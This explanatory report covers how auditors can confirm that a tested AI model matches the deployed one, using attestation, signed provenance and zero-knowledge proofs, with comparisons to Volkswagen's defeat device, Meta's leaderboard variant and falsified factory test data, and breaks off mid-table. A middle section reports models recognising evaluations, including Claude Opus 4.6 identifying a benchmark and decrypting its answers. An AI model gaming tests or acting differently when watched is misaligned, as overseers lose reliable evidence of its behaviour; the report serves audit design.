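By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, the protected environment costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The figure they give, 21.7 times, is for an ordinary processor without protection. Processing 1,000 requests of 300 tokens each takes 45 hours and costs $17.40 in the protected environment, compared with 25 minutes and 36 cents on the GPU. An auditor could easily afford this, so the price matters less than the size of the model. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

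Compression weakens the result more, because the signed hashes show that the compressed model came from the full one but not that the two behave alike. The compressed model answered noticeably fewer knowledge questions correctly. An auditor who tests a compressed model would need separate evidence that its safety behaviour matches the full model's.

The design also doesn't protect against someone who cuts the connection. A company that hosts the environment could stop a result from reaching the log. The auditor, who supplied the test, would notice that the result was missing but could not tell a deliberate interruption from a network fault.

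### When the company owns the machine

Attestation depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. The audited company often owns the machine, so it can open the case and work on the hardware for months without anyone watching. If it extracted the key, it could sign a result for a test that never ran, and the signature would still verify against the chip maker's certificate.

In 2025, several research teams with physical access to servers defeated leading trusted execution environments from Intel and AMD, and one team also undermined attestation for Nvidia's protected GPUs. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop such physical attacks. AMD planned no fix, although it had issued firmware updates for a related weakness disclosed in December 2024.

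Such updates help auditors because the measurements cover the firmware, so an auditor can refuse results from a version with a known fault. Where no update exists, the remaining defence is to control access to the machine. *AViD Workshop 2026* recommends enclosures that prevent physical attacks or at least record them. The auditor could also insist on a machine that belongs to someone else.

A cloud provider is a reasonable choice to host the protected environment if it is independent of the audited company. In the prototype, Amazon both designed that environment and owned the machines, so everyone had to trust Amazon. A similar arrangement would be unsatisfactory if Google, which develops leading models, designs AI chips and runs a cloud service, were audited on its own machines.

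Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers. A forger would then have to break every maker's hardware to make the results agree. However, the model and the test would be in several places, and breaking any one environment could leak both. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that audits at their two highest assurance levels, which take the least on trust, were not yet feasible.

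### Signed builds and signed models

A chip can attest to the hash of a model file, but the hash does not show how the company made the file. Software developers have a similar problem when they receive a program and want to know which source code it came from. They use provenance, a signed record of how someone made a file.

In-toto, an open-source framework, covers a whole sequence of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs the hashes of the files that went in and came out. Suppose a training run produces weights with the hash 452, safety training turns these into weights with the hash 245, and the release team packages the result. A verifier checks that each step started with the files the previous step produced. If someone swapped the weights after safety training, the hash of the release team's input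 would no longer be 245.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how difficult provenance is to forge when a developer builds a program:

- Level 1 requires provenance, but anyone involved could have written it.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it.
- Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from each other and to keep the signing key away from the developer's own build steps.

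In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first stable version of a tool for signing AI models. A large model usually consists of many files. The tool hashes each file and signs the list of hashes, so someone who downloads the model can check that nobody has changed, added or removed a file since the developer signed the model.

These tools work well against an outsider who tampers with a file on its way to the user, but are much weaker against the developer. Even at SLSA's third level, a company that runs its own build service controls the signing key and can make the service sign false provenance. For example, a training record might give the hash of a carefully screened dataset when the engineers used another. A genuine signature on a model also doesn't show that the model is safe.

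Kao's format for signed records of AI workflows has an optional field for a hardware attestation from the machine that did the work. Everything else in the record depends on the company's signature. The attestation can partly make up for this weakness, so an auditor who is unsure whether to trust the company should insist on it.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

With a zero-knowledge proof, an auditor doesn't have to trust the chip's maker or the machine's owner. The company first publishes a commitment to its model, which works like a hash of the weights. It then runs the test and computes a proof that the committed model produced the answers. The auditor can check the proof without having the weights, and "zero-knowledge" means the proof reveals nothing else about them.

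It may seem surprising that anyone can check a computation without repeating it. Language models consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and there is an old shortcut for checking those. Suppose the company multiplies

```
A = | 2  1 |     B = | 5  2 |     and reports  C = | 11   7 |
    | 3  4 |         | 1  3 |                      | 19  18 |
```

The auditor picks two random numbers, 3 and 10, and multiplies B by them:

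- 5 × 3 + 2 × 10 = 35
- 1 × 3 + 3 × 10 = 33

Multiplying A by 35 and 33 gives 103 and 237. If C is correct, multiplying C by the original 3 and 10 must give the same pair, and it does: 11 × 3 + 7 × 10 = 103 and 19 × 3 + 18 × 10 = 237. If the company had reported 6 instead of 7, the first number would have been 93.

For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, ordinary matrix multiplication takes 125 billion multiplications of single numbers, while the check takes 75 million. A false answer passes only if the random numbers happen to hide the error, so the company must not know them before it commits to its answer. Real proof systems derive these numbers by hashing the company's commitments. They apply related checks to every step of the model and use commitments in place of the matrices, so the auditor never sees the matrices themselves.

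The first applications of zero-knowledge proofs to audits handled only small models. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS*, used a toolkit called ezkl to prove the benchmark scores of models up to small transformers, the type of network used in chatbots. Users could then challenge the company providing the model to prove that a particular answer came from the model with the proven score.

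*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) extended the idea to training. The company commits to its training data as well as its weights, and proves that it trained the weights on that data. An auditor can then ask whether the data include a particular copyrighted work, and the company answers with another proof. The method handled image classifiers and simple recommendation systems.

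### Proving costs then and now

The early tools needed far too much memory to work on chatbots. In *NanoZK*'s (2026) comparison, ezkl could not handle a model width above 512 on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory. Width is how many numbers a model uses to represent each token, and large chatbots use thousands. A 2025 preprint cited in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reported a proving time of 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core.

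In 2024, zkLLM, a specialised system for proving model runs, handled a model with 13 billion parameters. It took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reported proofs of runs of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company and its academic partners tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses only about 17 billion for each token. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof of a Maverick run took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

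| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 32 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
| Proving speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 110 tokens per second |
| Cost relative to running the model | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |
| Size of one proof | 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens | 19 megabytes for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check one proof | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
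| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

The FlashProve figures for relative cost and checking time come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The systems ran on different hardware, so their speeds are only roughly comparable. Solberg estimates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token.

The time and storage these proofs require are now low enough for an audit. Suppose each of the 1,000 dangerous requests, with its answer, fills a window of 1,024 tokens. At FlashProve's speed, one GPU would need about 2.6 hours to prove all of them. The proofs would take up 19 gigabytes, and the auditor would need less than five hours to check them one after another. Before the first proof, the company would need about 39 minutes to compute a commitment to its model, and that commitment would cover roughly 16 million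 requests. Proving every answer from a popular chatbot would still be far too expensive, since the company would need dozens of times as much computing power.

### What the new proofs cover

Solberg points out that, by default, a FlashProve proof shows only that one token was the model's most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of an answer but applies a looser test. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, and FlashProve doesn't check those choices. It would also accept as complete an answer that the company had cut short. An auditor counting harmful answers would therefore need the optional setting and a separate way to detect cuts.

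Sable covers the whole answer, including the random choices and the point at which the model stops. But each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the whole model. Solberg therefore intends Sable for auditors of models whose weights are already public. These auditors could usually download the model and repeat the run for about a fortieth of the cost of a proof. Sable is more useful to someone who lacks the hardware to run the model, such as a court examining the result years later.

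Sable and FlashProve both prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model instead of the original, because a proof needs exact arithmetic. Chatbots normally use approximate decimal arithmetic, and the result can change slightly with the order in which a GPU adds the numbers. Sable's version picked the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in one set of texts. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set and 9.4% in another.

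If the company serves the original and proves the whole-number version, the audit covers a model that no customer uses. The company could avoid this by serving the whole-number version. Solberg's software for doing so generated text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version when handling 32 requests at once.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the substitution by proving answers from models in the number formats that companies normally use. One proof, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song has not yet completed the argument that this version of the system hides everything it should.

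Another method takes much less computation because it checks only a random part of the run. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the company commits to all the intermediate values of a run and then reveals those along a randomly chosen path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took about 12. A single check can miss a change outside the chosen path, and each proof reveals some of the weights. The method may suit frequent spot checks, with full proofs for the most important results.

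Software errors are another risk. FlashProve's developers wrote machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the formal proofs and the working code all describe the same system. Someone has to compare them by hand. A programming error could make the software accept a false proof even if the mathematics is sound.

Constantin reports that Anthropic expects outside evaluators to use such proofs to confirm that they are testing the model the company serves. This requires the company to provide proofs for answers from ordinary use as well as from the test. It also has to commit to one model in advance. Otherwise, it could commit to twenty versions, test them all, and submit only the proofs from the version with the fewest harmful answers. The auditor can prevent this by having the company register a single commitment with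 an outside witness before seeing the requests.

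## The Volkswagen defeat device and tests that misrepresent the product

The diesel cars Volkswagen sold in the United States from 2009 to 2015 ran the same software in the laboratory as on the road, but that software fully controlled pollution only when it detected a test. Comparing hashes of the software in the tested cars and the cars on sale would therefore not have revealed the defeat device.

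### How the software recognised a test

US regulators test a car's emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds, so every car gets the same test. The regulators measure several pollutants, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs.

Volkswagen described its method in a statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice in 2017. Its engineers could not design a diesel that would both meet the strict US limit for NOx and attract enough buyers, so in 2006 they began designing software that worked as follows:

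1. The software checked whether the car's driving matched one of the published schedules.
2. If it did, the engine ran in "dyno mode", with emissions below the limit.
3. Otherwise, the engine ran in "street mode", with much weaker emission controls and up to 35 times the permitted NOx.

In the larger engines, Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi varied the dose of a urea solution that removes NOx from the exhaust. Using less on the road allowed a smaller tank, which left more room in the boot.

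By 2012, parts were failing in some customers' cars. Engineers suspected that these cars were staying in dyno mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. To fix this, they made every car start in street mode and used the steering wheel's angle as a further sign of a test, because nobody steers on a dynamometer. Volkswagen installed this change in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement.

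The laboratory records had all four properties of a good record. Genuine instruments measured a real car, and nobody needed to alter the results afterwards or enter false ones, as staff at other manufacturers have done. A hash chain or write-once storage would have preserved an accurate but misleading number. Attestation would have confirmed that the tested car ran the same software as customers' cars.

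Volkswagen's applications for approval were false because they left out the software. US law already required carmakers to describe and justify any auxiliary emission control device, meaning a feature that changes how the emission controls work. A feature that weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted justification is a "defeat device", and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) will not approve a car that has one.

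### The road tests

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, paid West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions outside the laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested three cars on five Californian routes for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. The routes included a motorway into Los Angeles, a mountain road, and the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. WVU Today (2015), the university's news site, later identified the two cars with the highest emissions as Volkswagens.

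| Car | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the limit | NOx in the standard laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 15 to 35 | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea treatment | 5 to 20 | Just over a third of the limit |
| Third car, with urea treatment | 1 or less, but about 10 on the mountain road | Not tested |

The team also drove the second Volkswagen nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, although they fell below it on flat stretches at a steady speed.

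The portable equipment sampled gas directly from the exhaust pipe, and the team checked its calibration before and after every route. To rule out faulty equipment, they also ran it beside laboratory instruments while one of the Volkswagens was on a dynamometer, and the NOx readings agreed fairly well. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions, so cold engines did not explain the results either.

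Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against generalising from three cars. Their measurements showed that the laboratory result was a poor predictor of emissions on the road, but did not show why. The project was cheap, with an award of about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

Other companies' diesels also polluted more on the road than in tests. ICCT (2014) combined the American results with European data, covering 15 cars and 97 trips, and found average NOx emissions of about seven times the limit. A gap that large can arise without a defeat device, for example if engineers design a car to do well only in the narrow conditions of the test.

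### Eighteen months of false explanations

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. California's Air Resources Board, in coordination with the EPA, then asked the company increasingly specific questions. According to the statement of facts, supervisors chose to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014, employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults.

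That December, Volkswagen began a recall of about 500,000 US cars, which it said would fix the problem. California's regulator tested repaired cars and still found too much NOx. It also changed the laboratory test by repeating one phase of the standard schedule, and emissions rose as the run went on. This was a better way to look for a defeat device than rerunning the published test, because the changed test did not match the schedule the software detected.

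Audi's assurances misled the regulator for longer. In March 2015, its employees told the regulator that the larger engines did not have the same problem, and the regulator approved the new models the next day. That November, Audi admitted that those engines also had a defeat device.

The regulators' strongest leverage was their power to refuse to approve the 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for continuing the concealment at a meeting with the regulator the next day. An employee ignored the script and told the regulator that some cars treated emissions differently on a dynamometer. Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA made the case public on 18 September.

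Meanwhile, an in-house lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was imminent and that they should check their files, which several understood as advice to delete them. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, and some asked an outside engineering company to do the same. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files. The employees could not delete the road measurements because the university had them.

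### Penalties and trials

The statement of facts covers about 585,000 cars sold in the United States. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. The criminal fine was $2.8 billion, and the company had already agreed to a $15 billion civil settlement with environmental authorities and car owners, according to Associated Press' *Volkswagen pleads guilty in US diesel emissions scandal* (2017). US courts sent two employees to prison, Oliver Schmidt for seven years and James Liang for 40 months.

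German courts are still hearing cases. Audi's former chief executive, Rupert Stadler, received a suspended sentence and a €1.1 million fine in 2023 after admitting his role, according to Mexico Business News' *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Sentenced for Dieselgate Fraud in Germany*. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, received four and a half years in prison, and the engineer Hanno Jelden received two years and seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). The other two received suspended sentences.

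Those convictions are under appeal. The last of five large fraud trials opened on 24 November 2026 with six defendants, and hearings are scheduled until December 2028 (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*). In October 2026, an appeal court in Celle invalidated the shareholders' approval of Volkswagen's settlement with Stadler (n-tv, *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler*, 2026). Under the settlement, he was to pay €4.1 million, although the damage attributed to him was about €300 million (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef*, 2026).

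### Testing after Volkswagen

Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass a road test with portable equipment as well as a laboratory test. At first, a diesel could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre. The EU has since reduced this allowance. National authorities must also check vehicles already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 vehicles registered the year before. Carmakers must disclose auxiliary emission software to the approval authority.

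The road test seems to have worked for the pollutant it targeted. In 2019, Suarez-Bertoa and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre published road tests of 19 cars. The newer diesels met the 168-milligram limit. But carbon monoxide, which had no road-test limit, rose up to 7.5 times in more aggressive driving. Road tests have published limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, so a carmaker could still design for those conditions, though this is harder than recognising one fixed schedule.

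The EPA told carmakers in September 2015 that it would add kinds of test that it would not announce in advance. In January 2017, it accused Fiat Chrysler of hiding at least eight pieces of emission software in about 104,000 diesels. The company's US arm pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy in 2022. The engine maker Cummins agreed to pay a $1.675 billion penalty over alleged defeat devices in pickup trucks from model years 2013 to 2019, in the government's largest such case since Volkswagen. Cummins admitted no wrongdoing, but if the allegations were right, the new tests missed some devices for several years.

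Disclosure is the weakest of these reforms against deliberate fraud. US rules already required carmakers to disclose such software when Volkswagen concealed its own. A disclosure requirement mainly makes concealment easier to punish once someone has found it by other means.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

An AI company can mislead people about its product more simply by submitting a different model for testing. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its score on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The score ranked second, but it came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. When LMArena tested the released model, it came 32nd.

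LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants, and that this one was optimised for chat and also performed well on LMArena. It separately denied training its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit", and that Meta had used different models for different benchmarks.

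Meta's conduct was misleading but much less serious than Volkswagen's. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, and a leaderboard has no legal power to approve products. Anyone could also download the released model and test it, which is why people found the discrepancy within days. Customers would have more difficulty detecting such a discrepancy in a model they can use only through the company's servers.

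Submitting many versions of a model can mislead even if the company releases the highest-scoring one, because some will score well by luck. Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4.

### Models that recognise tests

The closer technical parallel to Volkswagen's software is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

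By early 2026, models' ability to recognize tests was interfering with audits. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In preliminary tests, the model often wrote that it was being evaluated, so Apollo thought the results would be weak evidence without substantial further experiments.

Anthropic found a more direct effect on results when it gave the same model 1,266 difficult web-research questions. In two cases, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, identified the test, and found and decrypted the answers. Two cases hardly change the score, and the extra caution towards AI-lab employees in the Transluce experiment was also small on average. The evidence that models can recognise tests is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this greatly changes their behaviour, though rare and dangerous exceptions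 can occur even when the average effect is small.

The comparison with Volkswagen fails on intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test-recognition software, and their supervisors approved it. A model can learn to recognise tests from its training data without anyone at the company wanting it to, so a gap between test results and ordinary use is not proof of fraud. Auditors may find no incriminating email and no specific code that causes the gap. But a company that discovers such a gap and reports only the favourable result is much closer to Volkswagen.

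### Is the tested model the one customers use?

These two problems need different checks:

| Check | Company submits another version | Same model recognises the test |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the hashes of the tested and deployed models | Detects it, if attestation or a proof covers both | Does not detect it |
| Repeat the test through an ordinary customer account | Detects it, if the company cannot identify the auditor | May miss it, if the requests still look like a test |
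| Compare test results with a random sample of real conversations | Can detect a difference in behaviour | Can detect a difference in behaviour |

Suppose the version with the extra filter gives 41 harmful answers to 1,000 dangerous requests. An auditor buys an ordinary subscription, sends 1,000 similar requests and gets 137 harmful answers. The gap is 9.6 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much chance alone would typically move it, is about 1.3 points, so the auditor can be confident that the two systems behave differently. With only 100 requests to each system, the standard error would be about 4 points and the evidence much weaker.

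An auditor can also compare the wording of answers. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin collected repeated answers to the same prompts from 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and from Meta's published model. They then tested whether each service's answers and the published model's answers could plausibly have come from the same source. Eleven of the services differed from the published model. The method requires a trustworthy reference copy of the model, and it does not show whether a difference comes from fraud, compression or a software error.

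The customer-side checks don't work well if the company can recognise the auditor's account and send its requests to a safer model. Auditors can use several unmarked accounts and mix their requests with ordinary ones. Random samples of real conversations avoid this problem, but they raise privacy concerns, contain few dangerous requests, and usually come from the company's own logs.

Even when the audited system honestly matches the deployed one, the match can soon become outdated, since companies often change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would combine periodic audits with automated monitoring of the deployed system's behaviour and settings. Under this arrangement, if the company removed the extra filter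 the day after the audit, the result of 41 would lapse at once instead of standing until the next audit.

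## Falsified test and certification data in manufacturing

Volkswagen's laboratory results were genuine measurements, but staff at many other manufacturers have changed their test results or made them up, sometimes for decades.

### From the test machine to the customer

Many buyers of metal don't test it themselves. The supplier sends a test certificate, often called a mill sheet, which lists properties such as strength and chemical composition. Suppose a customer orders aluminium with a tensile strength of at least 310 megapascals, meaning that it must withstand that much pull before it breaks. In a typical factory:

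1. A technician cuts a sample, and a machine pulls it until it breaks.
2. An inspector notes the reading, say 304, and types it into a database.
3. Quality staff compare it with the customer's specification. Since 304 is too low, they should retest the batch, scrap it, sell it for another use or ask the customer to accept it.
4. If the batch passes, a clerk issues the certificate.
5. The customer files the certificate and may pass the figures on to its own customers, so a false number can travel through several companies before it reaches an aircraft maker or a regulator.

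The following examples come from Kobe Steel's *当社グループにおける不適切行為に関するご報告* (2018), the Japanese metal producer's report on misconduct in its own group:

| Stage | What staff did |
|---|---|
| Test | Skipped the water-pressure test on some copper-alloy tubes and recorded a pass |
| Reading | Added a fixed amount to hardness readings after replacement parts made the instrument read lower |
| Data entry | Entered the production line's setting as the measured thickness of a plated layer |
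| Comparison | Opened the database and rewrote strength results that had failed |
| Certificate | Typed passing figures into the system that issued certificates |

A hash chain with outside checkpoints could reveal that the strength results were rewritten, but it could not expose the pressure test, hardness and plating entries, because they were false when first recorded.

### Kobe Steel

In October 2017, Kobe Steel announced that 525 customers had received products that did not meet their specifications. Investigators later identified another 163, according to Kobe Steel (2018). The total of 688 counts a customer more than once if several plants supplied it. The metal went into cars, aircraft, trains and drinks cans. In one year, the company's main plants shipped about 19,300 tonnes of affected aluminium sheet and extrusions, according to Kobe Steel (2017).

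At the Moka aluminium plant, staff had been rewriting failed results since at least the 1970s. They called this "tokusai", a word that normally refers to legitimate exceptions, such as shipping a substandard batch with the customer's consent. The practice was so routine that the plant calculated a "tokusai rate". The plant's last head before the scandal learned of the falsification when staff reported this rate at a half-yearly budget meeting.

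A subsidiary that made copper tubes kept a spreadsheet of falsified batches, including their true measurements. When a new batch failed, inspectors checked whether colleagues had falsified results for a similar product before. If so, they entered a passing figure without asking anyone. An auditor who found this spreadsheet would have had an accurate second set of records.

The falsification continued despite objections inside the company. Around 2009, the head of the Daian plant said it had to end, and the person who entered the certificate figures also wanted to stop. The casting department then got its own terminal with access to the certificate system, and its managers entered the false figures themselves.

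Some executives knew about the falsification. One had falsified results himself in about 1983 and later ran the aluminium and copper business. Another learned of the practice in April 2017 and decided to phase it out by about September, without halting shipments.

Kobe Steel's head office started auditing quality across the group after a breach of Japanese industrial standards at an affiliate in 2016. In August 2017 it asked every site to check a year of shipments. Staff compared each certificate with the original test data, and each customer's specification with the instructions given to the laboratory. The aluminium and copper business, which had started early, found the falsification by the end of August.

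Comparing certificates with the original data could not expose original data that had been invented. The president of one subsidiary learned in August 2017 that inspectors had been inventing pressure-test results, but did not report it, reasoning that the false original data would match the certificates. At another subsidiary, an employee who had altered a report for a customer wrote an accurate version during the checks and pretended that the customer had received that one. Both cases emerged after an outside committee took over the investigation in October.

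### Daihatsu

Carmakers must show regulators that a new model meets safety rules before they sell it. In Japan, officials watch some of the tests and accept the company's own results for others. Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, misled officials about its cars and its test results.

A whistleblower's report led Daihatsu to make its first admission in April 2023, covering 88,000 cars made in Thailand and Malaysia, according to CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal*. For side-collision tests, staff had modified the door lining to break without leaving sharp edges, a change that customers' cars did not have. In May, Daihatsu admitted that for two hybrid models it had submitted the result of a collision test on one side of the car as the result for the other.

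An independent committee then found 174 more irregularities in 25 categories of test, affecting 64 models and three engines, as Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications, Shipment Suspension* (2023) sets out. The committee divided them into three groups:

- 143 false statements in test reports or applications. For example, staff reported a headrest test on the driver's seat as a test on the passenger's seat.
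- 28 cases of tampering with the test vehicle or its settings. In some crash tests, a timer set off the airbags, although in customers' cars a sensor has to detect the crash.
- 3 cases of altering the original data.

Comparing reports with the original data might have exposed many of the 143 false statements. It would have helped much less with the 28 cases of tampering, because the instruments could correctly record a test of a doctored car.

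Irregularities at Daihatsu dated back to 1989 and became more frequent from 2014, according to Fortune (2023). The committee blamed very tight development schedules. Its chair, Makoto Kaiami, said that those in charge were under so much pressure that they could not report problems to their superiors. Daihatsu halted all shipments, although Toyota said it knew of no related accidents.

### The Japanese cases compared

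| Company | What staff did | Duration | Scale | How it came out | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobe Steel | Changed or invented test results | Since the 1970s or earlier | 688 customers, with some double counting | Internal review, 2017 | President resigned; ¥100 million fine |
| Nissan | Let unqualified staff carry out final inspections of cars | Since 1979 at one plant | About 1.2 million cars recalled | Ministry inspection, 2017 | Production for Japan stopped for over two weeks |
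| Subaru | Let unqualified staff carry out final inspections | More than 30 years | About 400,000 cars in the first recall | Internal check after Nissan's case, 2017 | Further recalls; chief executive gave up the post |
| Mitsubishi Electric | Skipped tests or invented results, for example on train air conditioners | More than 30 years | 197 cases of misconduct | Internal investigation, 2021 | President resigned |
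| Hino | Falsified emissions and fuel-economy tests of engines | Since 2003 or earlier | About 640,000 vehicles | Internal review after problems with US approvals, 2022 | US guilty plea and settlements worth $1.6 billion |
| Daihatsu | Falsified safety tests | Since 1989 | 64 models and 3 engines | Whistleblower, 2023 | All shipments halted; ministry withdrew approval of three models |
| Toyota | Submitted wrong data or departed from official test methods | Since 2014 | 7 models, then 7 more | Internal check ordered by the ministry, 2024 | Three models halted; ministry ordered reforms |

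These cases differ in seriousness. Some of Toyota's tests were harsher than the official ones, such as a collision with a heavier barrier, so the cars may well have been safe even though the company broke the rules. At Nissan, unqualified inspectors used qualified colleagues' stamps. The inspections may have happened as recorded, but the stamps named the wrong people, so the records were not authentic.

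The table leaves out many smaller scandals. In November 2018 alone, Hitachi Chemical's *当社製品における不適切な検査等に関する特別調査委員会の報告書について* (2018) reported that improper inspections had affected 2,329 customers, again counting some more than once. Kubota's *検査成績書に関する不適切行為の調査結果と再発防止策について* (2018), from the same month, disclosed false measurements on certificates for rolls used in steel mills.

In the largest recent case, the truck maker Hino, then a Toyota subsidiary, pleaded guilty in the United States in March 2025 to a conspiracy involving false emissions and fuel-consumption data. Its criminal fine of about $522 million was part of a $1.6 billion total. Kanadevia, an engineering group formerly called Hitachi Zosen, admitted in 2024 that staff had altered fuel-consumption data for more than 1,300 ship engines. According to a summary by Kanadevia, the resulting investigation extended to other works and subsidiaries.

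### Cases outside Japan

The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that Sapa Profiles, an aluminium company in Oregon, falsified thousands of certificates for hundreds of customers over 19 years. Staff changed the results of tensile tests.

NASA lost two climate satellites, in 2009 and 2011, because the rocket's nose cone did not fully open. NASA says its engineers traced both failures to Sapa's aluminium, and it put its losses at more than $700 million. The Fabricator's *NASA points to metals fraud for satellite failure* reported that Sapa agreed to plead guilty to mail fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice said the company and an affiliate agreed to pay $46 million. A court sent a laboratory supervisor to prison for three years.

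From 1985 to 2017, Elaine Thomas, the head of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel, many of them for US Navy submarines. Bradken, which had bought the foundry in 2008, paid $10.9 million in a settlement. Thomas said she had changed some results because she thought it was "stupid" for the Navy to require a test at −73 °C. In 2022, a judge sentenced her to 30 months in prison.

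Forgers can also attach a false certificate after the metal has left the factory. In 2024, the New York Times reported that some Boeing and Airbus planes contained titanium sold with forged documents. The documents named a Chinese producer, Baoji Titanium, which said it had not supplied the metal. Spirit AeroSystems, which made parts from the titanium, said more than 1,000 tests indicated that the planes were still safe. The buyers did not know who had made the titanium, and they had to find out separately whether it was sound.

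Routine falsification is therefore not unique to Japan, although nobody has comparable figures for how common it is in different countries. Japan has a long list of known cases partly because, after the scandals at Nissan and Daihatsu, the transport ministry told other carmakers to check their own records, and these checks uncovered more cases.

### Pressure, habit and weak inspection

Kobe Steel's investigators found several motives for falsification. Plants accepted orders they could not reliably fulfil, and rejecting every failed batch would have meant missing deadlines and perhaps losing customers. Some plants also had internal standards that were stricter than the customer's and almost impossible to meet. Quality staff, who should have stopped bad batches, worked under the managers responsible for production. The president acknowledged that he had looked only at profits, according to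 *Disclosing the quality-data falsification, and the management overhaul (2017)* on the company-history website The Shashi.

Many employees also believed that a product slightly below specification was still safe. They may usually have been right. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that Kobe Steel's case had revealed no safety problems by December 2017. By March 2018, the company considered safety checks complete for 520 of the first 525 customers. But Kobe Steel said that a materials maker could not easily judge the effect on a finished product. An employee who changes a strength figure may not know whether the metal will be used in a window frame or a rocket.

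Unreachable specifications explain only some of the falsification. Numbers were also easy to change, and nobody checked them. Kobe Steel's staff sometimes changed results that had already passed. At a heat-treatment subsidiary, salespeople who were short of time had not read the inspector's sheet, so they invented hardness figures for parts on the "pass" shelf.

Weak inspection better explains why the falsification lasted so long. Kobe Steel's aluminium and copper business was certified under ISO 9001, an international quality management standard, but falsification continued there for decades. A direct comparison of certificates with test data then exposed much of it within weeks. Outside inspectors could have made the same comparison.

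To catch falsification, inspectors need to trace some figures back to the instrument and repeat some tests themselves. More of the usual inspections would not necessarily have helped, since an inspector can read a plant's quality manual every year without opening its test database.

### How the cases came to light

Counting the seven companies in the table, Kanadevia and the three cases outside Japan gives eleven:

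| First exposed by | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own review | 6 | Kobe Steel, Subaru, Mitsubishi Electric, Hino, Toyota, Kanadevia |
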